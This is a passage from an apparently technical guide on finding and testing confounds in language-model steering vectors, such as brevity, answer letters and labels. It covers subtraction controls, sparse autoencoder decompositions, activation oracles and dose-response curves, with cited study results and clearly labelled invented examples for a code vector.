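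The projection may have removed too little. A classifier could still identify a question's maths subject from the remainder with 25% accuracy, compared with 39% from the removed four-dimensional part and 14% by chance. The classifier test also doesn't show that the steering vector's own contamination lay in those four directions, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy under a tight token limit is also ambiguous, because any vector that shortens the reasoning will help the model finish within the limit.

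### Steering with and without the component

The builder should score working examples, answer length and fluency separately, because a single score can't distinguish the behaviour from its confound. The builder should then compare unsteered answers, as a baseline, with answers steered by four vectors of equal norm: the original, the original with the confound direction subtracted, the confound direction alone, and the original with a random direction subtracted.

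Removing randomly chosen directions is a weak control because it barely changes the vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing twelve random directions takes out on average 0.3% of a vector's squared length. To match the real removal, the builder can instead remove a random direction whose cosine with v equals the confound's, here 0.6. If the directions for examples and brevity are orthogonal and their effects add, the four vectors should have the following effects.

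| Vector, scaled to length one | Towards examples | Towards brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Brevity subtracted | 1.00 | 0 |
| Brevity alone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random subtraction of matched size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The builder uses the same questions for every vector and hides the vector's identity from the judge. The builder also needs to test several steering strengths, because differences may appear only at high ones. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a plain difference-in-means vector and an orthogonalised one diverged at high strengths, where the plain vector damaged fluency earlier on the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

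Replacing four paragraphs with six lines of code shortens an answer even if the vector doesn't encode brevity. The builder should therefore use working examples that the model writes when prompted for them as the baseline for length, and count only additional shortening in the steered examples as a side effect.

| Working examples after subtraction | Additional shortening after subtraction | Effect of the brevity direction alone | Likely explanation |
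|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or increase | Disappears | Shorter answers, no more examples | Brevity was a separable confound |
| Fall sharply | Disappears | Shorter answers and more examples | Brevity itself leads to examples, the estimated direction contains the target, or the judge favours short answers |
| Fall sharply | Disappears | Shorter answers, no more examples | The components work only together, or rescaling has magnified noise |
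| Stay | Remains | Shorter answers, no more examples | Later layers link examples to brevity, or the estimate missed part of brevity |
| Stay | Remains | None | The estimate is not a direction that the model uses to control length |

To resolve the second row, the builder can estimate brevity again from explanations alone and run the code in the steered answers instead of relying on the judge. If the new direction still produces working examples, brevity itself probably leads to them. If the random subtraction reduces examples just as much, the loss in the third row is not specific to brevity. If fluency falls with the cleaned vector, the builder should repeat the comparison at a lower strength, since the vector now pushes harder along whatever remains.

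*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) gives an example of the fourth row. It took the vector for a targeted behaviour and subtracted its component along the vector for an untargeted one. Steering with the resulting vector could still produce both behaviours. Overlap between the two vectors therefore did not fully explain the side effect, so someone building a steering vector who gets this result cannot assume that a more precise subtraction will remove it.

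*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* ran most of this comparison on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of its vectors came from instructions to take or avoid risk in a card game or a balloon game. One instruction said "Take maximum risks" but also told the model to flip as many cards as possible. To test the effect of such cues, the researchers built twelve shortcut directions for quantities, task vocabulary, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and steered with each one separately. One direction came from contrasting turning over many cards with turning over few, without mentioning risk. It changed play in the card game by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the risk instruction on the same scale. A direction for task vocabulary, with the number of cards held constant, had no clear effect.

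Subtracting all twelve directions left the instruction vectors with 32% of their effect on the games (95% interval 18–47%), while vectors built from the model's own choices in the games kept 74%. The 32% figure depends on the averaging method, and a ratio of average effects gives 14%. With either method, the instruction vectors' remaining effect stayed within the range set by random directions at every strength tested. Most of the loss came from the quantity cues, as in the second row of the table.

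### Does the removed property belong to the behaviour?

In the card game, a player takes risks by turning over more cards, so the subtraction may have removed the behaviour itself rather than a shortcut. According to the study, the cues may indeed express part of the intended policy. If the specification calls for a general willingness to take risks, an effect that depends on large quantities is a serious weakness. But if it only says "turn over more cards", quantity is the target and removing it is a mistake.

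The steering comparison shows whether the model's behaviour depends on a component, but not whether anyone wanted that component. If subtracting the direction for code blocks halves the number of working examples, the model evidently relies on that direction to produce working code. But working code outside a block may still satisfy the specification, so the builder could reasonably keep the component because it helps produce working code, without adding code blocks to the requirements.

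A long working example without commentary can test whether brevity is part of the behaviour. If the example fully complies, brevity isn't part of it, although the author may still accept shorter answers as a consequence. Rebuilding the pairs suits an author who accepts them, because it keeps any brevity that the model associates with examples. If the author requires answers of unchanged length, subtraction is worth trying, and the length of the steered answers will show whether it worked. If the author hasn't decided, the builder should keep both vectors and show the author answers from each.

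## How can unsuspected components be found?

Matching, crossed designs and subtraction all start from a list of suspected confounds. The list for the code vector has only four entries (length, code formatting, topic and tone), whereas Ong and colleagues found more than 20 side effects for each steered behaviour. Reading top-activating examples can reveal some of the missing confounds, but not reliably.

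A builder can at least estimate how much of the vector the list leaves out, using one estimated direction for the behaviour and one for each listed confound. Suppose a code vector of length one has components of 0.7 along examples and 0.5 along brevity, and these two directions are orthogonal (all numbers for the code vector are again invented). Together they account for 0.49 + 0.25, or 74%, of the squared length. The remainder has a length of √0.26, or about 0.51, slightly larger than the brevity component.

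Part of this remainder is sampling noise. To see how much, the builder can compute the vector separately from two halves of the contrast pairs and compare the remainders. A cosine near zero suggests noise, while a cosine of 0.8 means the remainder is systematic, so either the list is incomplete or the estimated directions are inaccurate. This comparison doesn't identify any missing component.

### Why not use an existing sparse autoencoder?

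A sparse autoencoder could in principle name the missing parts. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W terms are learned matrices and the b terms are learned constants called biases. The function σ sets negative values to zero, so only a few of the many features are active at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and researchers have described many features by reading the texts that activate them. A steering vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so a builder could feed it to the encoder and hope to get a list of its components, such as "working code, short answers, Python".

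Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why a list of the autoencoder features that a steering vector activates most strongly is misleading. They built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from Gemma 2 2B. They then fed this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros to a published autoencoder with 16,384 features. The same two features activated most strongly both times, at 95.0 and 36.3 for the steering vector and 89.1 and 35.9 for the zeros. They were also the top two for vectors built for six other behaviours. A vector of zeros contains nothing to decompose, so these activations came mainly from the encoder's biases.

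The biases dominate because a steering vector is unlike the activations on which the autoencoder was trained. It is much shorter, and it lacks a large component that activations share whatever the text, because subtracting negatives from positives cancels that component. On random text, the shared component is strongly negative along the top feature's direction, and the autoencoder has learned a positive bias that offsets it. In the steering vector, nothing offsets the bias, so the feature seems highly active. Scaling the vector up, for instance by a factor of ten, doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't restore the shared component.

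The encoder also misses negative components. A steering vector can lower some features while raising others, but feature activations are never below zero, so the encoder gives the lowered features an activation of zero. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on the positive or negative corrigibility prompts were more active on the negative ones. Among the 100 features with the largest average differences for each of seven behaviours, 44 to 58 had negative differences. For the code vector, a feature for step-by-step explanation would probably be among the lowered features, so the list would omit the "rather than explanations" half of the specification.

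A negative component can also show up as a different, positive one. The corrigibility vector had a strong negative projection onto one feature, which was active on the negative prompts. Another feature was rarely active on positive or negative prompts, but its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with the first, so moving backwards along the first direction means moving forwards along the second. The encoder therefore listed the second feature as part of the vector. Mayne and colleagues suggest that steering may lower the first feature where it is already active and raise the second elsewhere. If so, no single list of features describes the vector for all inputs.

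To avoid both problems, Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding first and subtracting afterwards. The builder encodes every positive and negative activation separately, then takes the average difference Δf_k for each feature k. All inputs are now ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. With d_k as the direction of feature k, the steering vector is

v = Σ Δf_k d_k + e

where e is the average reconstruction error on the positives minus that on the negatives. The builder can calculate e and see how much of the vector the features miss. It may be large, because each pair involves two encodings and because a dictionary learned from general text may have no direction for what separates one set of code answers from another.

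### Training a dictionary on the differences

Hiramatsu and colleagues instead trained a small autoencoder on the differences between positive and negative activations, an idea they credit to earlier work. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, splits a difference-in-means vector into directions that a language model can describe. In their main example, the positives came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and the negatives from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each at two depths. The method has six steps:

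1. Pair the activations. Each token in a positive response gets the negative token, from the same batch, whose activation has the highest cosine with its own. Several positives can share a negative.
2. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair. If the two tokens are similar, most of what remains should come from their contexts.
3. Train an autoencoder with 16 directions on these differences, with about four directions active for each. The decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a sum of the directions with coefficients of zero or more.
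4. Steer the model with each direction on ten general instructions. A language model compares the steered and unsteered answers and describes the change.
5. Test the description on 128 new instructions. A judge scores from 0 to 2 how well each steered answer fits it.
6. Keep the directions that judges consider relevant to the positive data, whose average score exceeds 1, and that don't duplicate one another.

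This design deals with both problems that Mayne and colleagues found. The autoencoder learns from differences, so the shared component is missing from its training data too. Its coefficients still cannot be negative, but it can learn "less explanation" as a separate direction.

Because pairing uses some negatives more often than others, the average of the paired differences is not exactly the difference-in-means vector. After rescaling the difference-in-means vector to the typical length of the training differences, Hiramatsu and colleagues still reconstructed it closely, with a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97, using 9 to 14 of the 16 directions.

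Someone looking for confounds should change the last step. The relevance filter discards directions that seem unrelated to the positive data, and a confound may be one of these. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that the filter should depend on the application. For the code vector, the builder should keep every direction whose description predicts the change on new instructions. Some of those instructions should be code questions, since a direction that affects only code would seem to do nothing on general ones. The result might look like this:

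| Coefficient in the code vector | Description of the direction | Score on new instructions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Gives code that runs | 1.7 | Specified behaviour |
| 0.44 | Answers in one or two sentences | 1.6 | Listed confound |
| 0.35 | Uses Python whatever language the user asked about | 1.5 | Unlisted |
| 0.20 | Sounds confident | 0.4 | Description failed |

The third row describes a newly suspected component. To test it, the builder can count the programming languages in the contrast data, vary the language in the held-out responses, and compare steering with and without that component. The fourth direction contributes to the vector, but its description is wrong and someone has to write a better one.

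### Are the parts more consistent than the whole?

To evaluate the directions, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with each one on 128 further instructions and had a judge name the most prominent concept that steering added to each answer. They converted these names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing meaning, and took the average cosine similarity between them. A high value means the direction adds similar concepts whatever the instruction. The table gives the results for medical text, averaged over the directions that passed the filter, with the number of those directions in brackets.

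| Model and depth | Difference in means | Dictionary directions | Random differences | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, half | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Qwen, three quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Llama, half | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Llama, three quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |

The difference-in-means vector scored 0.143 to 0.205, and the dictionary directions averaged 0.329 to 0.455. At the later Qwen layer, the difference-in-means vector added concepts as varied as mouse models, immune signalling and fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The four dictionary directions at that layer concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, disease, and framing a topic in terms of research studies. The last looks like an unsuspected confound, because the positive examples all came from questions about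 research. Someone who wanted the vector to add only medical content could end up with a model that keeps referring to studies.

The filter accounts for some of the improvement, because a direction passes only if it has much the same effect on many instructions. To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the 16 dictionary directions with 16 differences drawn at random from the training data and filtered them in the same way. Across both datasets, the random differences that passed were more consistent than the difference in means in five of the seven settings where any passed. The dictionary directions were more consistent than the random differences in six of those seven settings, though only narrowly for Llama's later layer. The dictionary had a clearer advantage in the number of directions that passed, with 36 of 128 compared with 13 of 128 for the random differences.

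The second dataset contrasted unsafe responses with safe ones. The dictionary directions were again more consistent than the difference in means in three of four settings, but at Qwen's middle layer they averaged 0.438 against 0.504. The difference-in-means vector at that layer mostly produced text about cyberattacks, so it was already narrow. Consistency therefore does not show that a vector matches its specification, because a vector dominated by one confound would also be consistent. The exception also depended on the dictionary's random seed and size. The directions averaged 0.574 against 0.505 with a different seed, and 0.538 with 64 directions instead of 16.

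Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds orthogonal directions and ranks them by how much of the differences' total squared length each captures. They tested each of the first 16 directions with both signs. These directions were more consistent than the dictionary's in five of the eight settings, so the consistency scores give little reason to prefer an autoencoder.

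Singular vectors and the dictionary found different concepts. The singular vectors for medical text included climate change and environmental damage, which the dictionary did not produce. The dictionary gave finer concepts as it grew. At Qwen's middle layer on the second dataset, going from 16 to 128 directions raised the number that passed from 7 to 33 for the dictionary and from 7 to 11 for singular vectors. A builder with the resources to judge both sets of directions could run both methods and collect suspected components from each.

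A dictionary can separate two attributes only if one sometimes occurs without the other. Suppose every positive in the code data were a short working example and every negative a long explanation. Every difference would then contain u_example + u_short. A single direction for the sum would reconstruct this as well as two separate directions, with one active coefficient instead of two, so sparse training tends to learn the combined direction. The most consistent confounds are therefore the hardest to find this way. Adding some long examples and short explanations to the training data would help, but the builder can only do this for a confound they already suspect.

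The results also depend heavily on language models, which described the directions, scored the descriptions and named the concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check the models' output against. They used about 6,550 training responses on each side, far more than most builders collect for one vector. They obtained the descriptions by adding vectors 0.8 to 1 times as long as the average activation. This is a high strength, so a builder should check the descriptions again at the strength they intend to use.

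### Subtracting features judged irrelevant

With fewer examples, an existing dictionary is more practical. In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from 50 multiple-choice pairs for each of five concepts, including sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and corrigibility. They encoded the positive and negative examples separately with an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, as Mayne and colleagues had proposed, and kept the features that were more active on the positives. They then used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the concept, based on the feature's description. On average, it classified 7.6 features as relevant and 104 as irrelevant.

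The refined vector is

v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise is a weighted average of the irrelevant features' directions. The directions in v_useful belong to features that the contrast data missed but whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini also scored the steered answers to 50 open-ended questions per concept.

| Vector | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
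| Original | 45.6% |
| Irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% |
| Relevant features added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Adding features helped twice as much as subtracting them. Subtraction alone produced nine more successful answers out of 250, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, and no concept accounted for more than two of the nine. Wang and colleagues also tuned the settings for each concept. For corrigibility, they tried 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃, with success rates from 86% to 98%, and reported the highest. A gain from the best of 25 settings on 50 questions may well shrink on new questions.

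Wang and colleagues' subtraction also differs from removing a component with the projection formula, because it weights each irrelevant feature by its average activation on the positives, not by how much it contributes to the steering vector. If a feature has an average activation of 10.0 on the positives and 9.9 on the negatives, it contributes only 0.1 to the difference, but its weight is based on the 10.0. Subtraction may therefore push the model away from that feature while leaving too much of another in the vector. The method also ignores features that are more active on the negatives, which were roughly half of the most important ones in Mayne and colleagues' experiments.

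### Can a description decide what counts as noise?

The method uses GPT-4o-mini to decide from a short description whether a feature is relevant to the behaviour, and some of its decisions are doubtful. For example, it classified a feature for expressions of agreement in conversations as relevant to both corrigibility and sycophancy. A vector meant to make a model accept correction may therefore keep a component that also makes it flatter users. The final scores might not reveal this, because GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers. If it wrongly classifies ready agreement as willingness to accept correction, it will keep the feature and then give the resulting answers high scores.

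Descriptions can also lead to the opposite error, dismissing a feature that matters. GPT-4o-mini classed a feature for punctuation and formatting symbols as noise for hallucination, which seems reasonable. It might well do the same for the code vector, but the model may need that feature to write brackets and indentation, without which the code won't run. The descriptions come from texts that activate a feature, which may reveal little about its effect on the output. Like *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how interpretable features are and how well they steer, in this case across several model sizes and autoencoder designs. Hiramatsu and colleagues' descriptions are safer in this respect because they come from steered answers and must also hold for new instructions.

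Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing features that look irrelevant sometimes improved steering. Wang and colleagues report a 3.6-point gain but no comparison with subtracting randomly chosen features, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the feature descriptions.

A builder can test the classification on the code vector:

- Give the labelling judge the full specification, including its exclusions, and use a different judge for the steered answers.
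- Subtract the same number of randomly chosen features, with similar activations, and compare the results.
- Divide the 104 or so "irrelevant" features into eight groups of 13 and subtract one group at a time. If the number of working examples falls, that group contains something the behaviour depends on, whatever the descriptions suggest.

### Asking another model about the vector

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer written questions about another model's activations, so a builder could give one the code vector and ask what it represents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested them on models with hidden knowledge. In 21% of cases, their oracle named a secret word that the other model never wrote, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It found a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.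 For facts about invented people, accuracy was about 14% with open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles could also interpret differences between two models' activations, which were not in their training data, so they may work on steering vectors too. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and give no sign of doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found accuracies of 17% to 65% across four oracles on the secret-word task. The oracles' stated confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. Scoring a list of possible answers worked better, but a builder has no such list for an unsuspected confound. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used a method that needs no list: they repeated the question and kept an answer only if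 at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases with an answer. If an oracle repeatedly answers "Python" for the code vector, the builder has a reason to vary the programming language in the held-out responses, but no evidence yet that the vector encodes the language.

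## Does the steered behaviour survive a change of test?

The checks so far suggest that the code vector may encode brevity, and perhaps a preference for Python. To test whether these affect the model's behaviour, a builder can keep the vector, layer, token positions and strength fixed, then change one feature of the test that is irrelevant under the specification. The effect should persist if the vector encodes the specified behaviour, but if the effect shrinks or moves elsewhere, it depended at least partly on the feature that changed.

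Keeping the settings fixed across tests matters because a builder who retunes the steering strength for each test may find a strength that works each time and never notice that the effect depends on the test. The builder also needs the unsteered model's results on each new test, since the new test may be harder even without steering.

### Changing what the answer letters mean

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, worked mainly with NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat is expected of a chef, for example, but taboo for an engineer. The researchers built vectors to shift four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from one label towards another, such as from "taboo" to "expected". They took the activations for these vectors from the last token before the answer. Every prompt they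 used to build the vectors listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so favouring "expected" could not be distinguished from favouring the letter C in that format.

Their method, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, separates the two by reassigning the letters while the vector stays fixed. There are two main outcomes to distinguish:

- **Semantic-label following** means that steering favours whichever letter now stands for the target label.
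- **Extraction-index following** means that steering favours the letter that stood for the target label when the vector was built.

Suppose the letters are reassigned so that A stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector from taboo to expected shows semantic-label following if it raises A relative to B. It shows extraction-index following if it raises C relative to A, the letters that stood for expected and taboo when the vector was extracted. Gao and colleagues measured each effect as the change in the difference between the two letters' log probabilities, minus the change produced by random vectors of the same length. Averaged over models and label pairs, the effect was 4.63 with the original letters. After this remapping, the extraction-index effect was 3.00 and the semantic-label effect was −0.33. If the logarithms are natural, steering multiplied the odds of the old target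 letter against the old source letter by about 20 and reduced the odds of the intended label against its rival by about a quarter.

A vector that acted on letters alone would probably have done even worse. If it raised C by 1.5 and lowered A by 1.5 without affecting B, the extraction-index effect would be 3.00 but the semantic-label effect would be −1.5. The observed semantic-label effect of −0.33 suggests that the vectors also encoded some of the intended meaning. Across all five remappings, the extraction-index effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the semantic-label effect from −0.97 to 2.18. The extraction-index effect was larger in every remapping.

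Each letter had also always appeared in the same row, so Gao and colleagues varied the row order and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The effect followed the symbols more than the rows in all four models, but it was much weaker with new symbols. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 3.36 with A/B/C to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with digits, so most of it depended on the original letters rather than on an abstract "third option". Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception in this larger comparison, with a semantic-label effect of 2.20 and an extraction-index effect of 1.55.

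To find which part of the vector was responsible, they computed the directions in which a small change to the activation most alters a model's preference among the three letters. Between 4 and 16 directions were enough, depending on the model. The vector's component along these directions (the letter component) contained 15.4% of its squared norm, but steering with that component alone kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect. Steering with the remainder, which contained the other 84.6%, kept 1.0%. (The percentages of the effect kept come from changes in answer probabilities, a different scale from the 3.00 above.) A component's share of the squared norm can therefore be a poor guide to its share of the steering effect. Subtracting the letter component didn't produce a cleaner vector, because the remainder had little effect on letters or labels.

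One dataset, Social Chemistry 101, showed the opposite pattern. The models judged actions to be bad, ok or good, and the average effect favoured the labels under all five remappings. The subject matter may not be the reason, because Gao and colleagues also used different prompts, a slightly higher steering strength and, for three of the four models, earlier layers. On NormBank, steering halfway through the models also favoured the labels, whereas steering three quarters of the way through favoured the letters.

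Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by building vectors under all six letter assignments, averaging them and restoring the original length. The averaged vector favoured the labels in three of the four models, and its letter preference in the fourth was small. Its effect with the original letters was 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the first vector, but it had a larger effect when the models had to write the label itself (3.91 compared with 2.85). But neither vector helped the models tell contexts apart. Adding the same vector for the chef and the engineer pushes both answers towards "expected", which changes the score without improving the judgement.

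### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

A vector may also work on multiple-choice questions without changing the model's open-ended answers. Gao and colleagues steered two Llama 2 chat models with published vectors for three behaviours. Three language models scored the open-ended answers from 0 to 10, and their scores correlated strongly with human ratings of 180 answers (r = 0.93).

| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in open-ended score (95% interval) |
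|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The two columns have different scales, and the open-ended tests used twice the steering strength, so only the direction of each change is comparable. Someone relying on multiple choice would have accepted the refusal vector and rejected the sycophancy vector, but the open-ended answers support the opposite decision in both cases. One judge recorded no change in refusal, which suggests that the questions left little room for it to vary and may partly explain the refusal result. The averages also combine models that responded differently. Hallucination rose by 2.72 in the larger model and by an uncertain 0.29 in the smaller one.

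The code specification concerns free-form answers, so a builder should test the code vector on those. A multiple-choice question about whether the model prefers examples or explanations would be a poor substitute.

### Steering where the model is already right

Another informative change is to steer the model on questions it already answers correctly. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* introduces this test as Cross-Rule Transfer. Its main model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, had to classify whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. The model correctly labelled "Alice is a friend of Bob" as entailing "Bob is a friend of Alice". But it also labelled "Alice is married to Bob" as entailing "Alice is married to Alice", and it identified none of 4,957 contradictions.

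The researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes, at layer 13 of 16. When they applied the vector only to the kinds of question the model had been failing, accuracy rose to 100%. It looked as if steering had repaired the model's ability to detect contradictions.

Cross-Rule Transfer applies the same vector to other rules that use the same two answers and on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate. A genuine repair should do little harm to accuracy on these rules. On 500 entailment questions, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and every error after steering was a false "contradiction". The 95% margin of error on the steered accuracy is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

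The cause was what the paper calls a label-outcome confound. On contradiction questions, success and failure coincided with the two possible answers, so the vector mostly encoded the difference between those answers. The paper suggests balancing successes and failures within each label but does not test this. Balancing would be difficult here because the model gets only 2 of 500 entailment questions wrong.

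Four controls support this explanation to different degrees:

- **Changing the answer score directly.** The researchers added a constant to the model's score for the word "contradiction" instead of steering. On three other reasoning tests, with 100 questions each, this gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. On one of them accuracy was 50% before and after steering, because the model had switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction".
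- **Shuffling successes and failures.** A vector built after randomly relabelling the two groups also scored 100% on contradiction questions. Shuffling should leave only chance differences between the groups, but the answer word is probably the largest of these, and rescaling the vector restores its strength. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.
- **Moving the vector to another model.** The researchers fitted a linear map from Llama's activations to those of Qwen 3.5 9B. The mapped vector raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%. They conclude that both models represent the answer labels similarly, but a real reasoning feature might transfer in the same way.
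- **Steering at an early layer.** At layer 2, accuracy rose by only 15 percentage points and 3,465 correct answers became wrong. This fits an effect that depends on being close to the output, although early layers can be poor places to steer for other reasons.

In a more direct test, steering only at the final label token gave the full improvement, while steering only as the model wrote its reasoning gave none.

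The main result rests on one small model. The paper includes Qwen 3.5 9B as a comparison rather than an independent test, because the model's unsteered accuracy on the entailment rules was 45.2%, below the 95% threshold. Steering raised its accuracy to 74.2% by pushing its answers towards "entailment", which is consistent with a label bias.

The effect of weaker steering is also unclear. The collapse occurred at a strength of 1.5. The paper's text states that no lower strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark for strengths between 0.25 and 1. If the table is right, weaker steering may have helped without damaging entailments. That still wouldn't prove a repair, because if the model leans less strongly towards "entailment" on contradiction questions than on the others, a moderate push towards "contradiction" could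 correct those answers and leave the others unchanged.

The protocol also classifies a vector as a genuine repair on too little evidence. A vector passes if accuracy on the familiar rules stays above the threshold, but one with no effect on those questions would pass too. Passing rules out little more than a damaging push towards one answer at the tested strength.

### Changing the test for the code vector

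The code specification has no answer letters, but the builder can change the programming language, the kind of question and the requested length. The table gives invented results, as percentages of answers, for 100 questions of each kind at four steering strengths.

| Questions | Measured | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | What the specification predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, as in the contrast data | Working example | 40 | 62 | 81 | 70 | Rises |
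| Shell and SQL | Working example | 35 | 50 | 66 | 52 | Rises about as much |
| Code questions asking for at least 500 words | Working example | 45 | 60 | 72 | 58 | Rises |
| The same questions | At least 500 words | 90 | 74 | 41 | 15 | Stays the same |
| Conceptual, such as why people dislike global variables | Working example | 10 | 24 | 52 | 78 | Undecided |
| Unrelated to code | Contains code | 0 | 1 | 8 | 45 | Stays the same |
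| Already answered with a working example | Working example | 94 | 95 | 93 | 71 | Stays the same |

At strength 1, working examples rise by 41 percentage points for Python and 31 for shell and SQL. The gap might mean that the vector is partly specific to Python, but 100 questions of each kind are too few to tell. If all answers are independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap is about ±18 points, and 400 of each kind would reduce it to ±9. The builder should also prompt the unsteered model for working examples in every language. If prompting also produces fewer in SQL, the gap may exist because the model is worse at SQL.

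The requests for long answers provide clearer evidence. The share of responses reaching 500 words falls from 90% to 41% at strength 1, even though users asked for that length. A tendency for examples to be short doesn't justify this, because the model could have written a longer program or several examples. Here the brevity component found in the held-out responses makes the model less likely to give users the length they asked for.

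The conceptual questions have no correct result until the author decides whether they are in scope. Non-code questions are easier to judge, since steering should not add code to a recipe. At strength 0.5, steering almost never adds code to answers to non-code questions, but at strength 2 nearly half of those answers contain code.

The last row adapts Cross-Rule Transfer. The builder selects questions that the unsteered model answers with a working example, then generates new unsteered answers for the baseline. Reusing the answers used for selection would set the baseline at 100%, so ordinary variation between samples would look like damage from steering. In the table, strengths up to 1 do no visible harm, but strength 2 breaks about a quarter of the examples.

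Each test should change as little as possible. If the SQL questions are also harder, a smaller effect could come from the difficulty instead of the language. The builder can avoid this by asking for the same small tasks in each language.

### What the dose-response curve reveals

Each row of that table is a dose-response curve, which shows how a behaviour changes with steering strength. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured such curves for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They tested six strengths from 0 to 2.5 at several layers, and a language model judge scored each trait from 0 to 100.

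A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at full strength. A "steerable" trait started below 70, gained at least 10 points and showed a rising trend at one or more layers. An "intractable" trait started below 70 and gained too little, or gave no usable contrast data. By these definitions, 28 of 53 traits were steerable in Qwen3 8B and 18 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The remaining trait, "evil", was left out for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write positive examples of it. The counts depend on the cut-offs, since changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabelled up to ten traits per model.

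The unsteered score matters because a flat curve can mean either that the vector doesn't encode the trait or that the score was already near its maximum. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, so a vector for one of them can raise the score only slightly, even if it encodes the trait perfectly. If a model already included working examples in 95% of its answers to code questions, the code vector would seem to do nothing. The builder would need to try a negative strength, which should reduce the number of examples, or use harder questions.

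Results at strengths between the endpoints are also informative. Zeng and colleagues calculate the gain from strengths 0 and 2.5 alone, averaged over layers, so a trait that peaks early and then declines gets a lower gain than its best result suggests. In the code table, working examples for Python peak at 81% and then fall to 70%, probably because stronger steering damages the code. Comparing only strengths 0 and 2 would miss the 81% peak.

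Plotting the wanted and unwanted effects against steering strength shows whether any strength gives an acceptable compromise. At strength 0.5, the code vector adds 22 points of working examples for Python and almost no code to unrelated answers, but long answers already fall by 16 points. Lowering the strength therefore removes the unwanted code before it removes the shortening. The author has to either accept the remaining shortening or remove it from the data or the vector.

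A smoothly rising curve does not show what the vector encodes. In the code table, examples and shortening both rise steadily up to strength 1, as they would for any vector that encodes both. Some behaviours might also increase because steering disrupts the model in general. Hallucination, for example, was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3 8B, and pushing a model away from its usual activations could by itself make it invent more facts. Random vectors of the same length would help to test this, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include them. They also did not use vectors from shuffled labels or test negative strengths systematically.

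### Can different vectors pass the same tests?

Suppose the builder repairs the code vector and it passes every test in the table. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this would still not single out one direction as the model's representation of the behaviour, because the direction is non-identifiable, meaning that different directions would produce the same observations.

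Their proof assumes that steering changes the output approximately linearly. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If o is the list of logits and J is the matrix describing how each logit responds to small changes in the activation, then

o_steered ≈ o + αJv

Now take a direction v₀ to which the logits do not respond, so that Jv₀ = 0. Adding it to the steering vector gives

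J(v + v₀) = Jv

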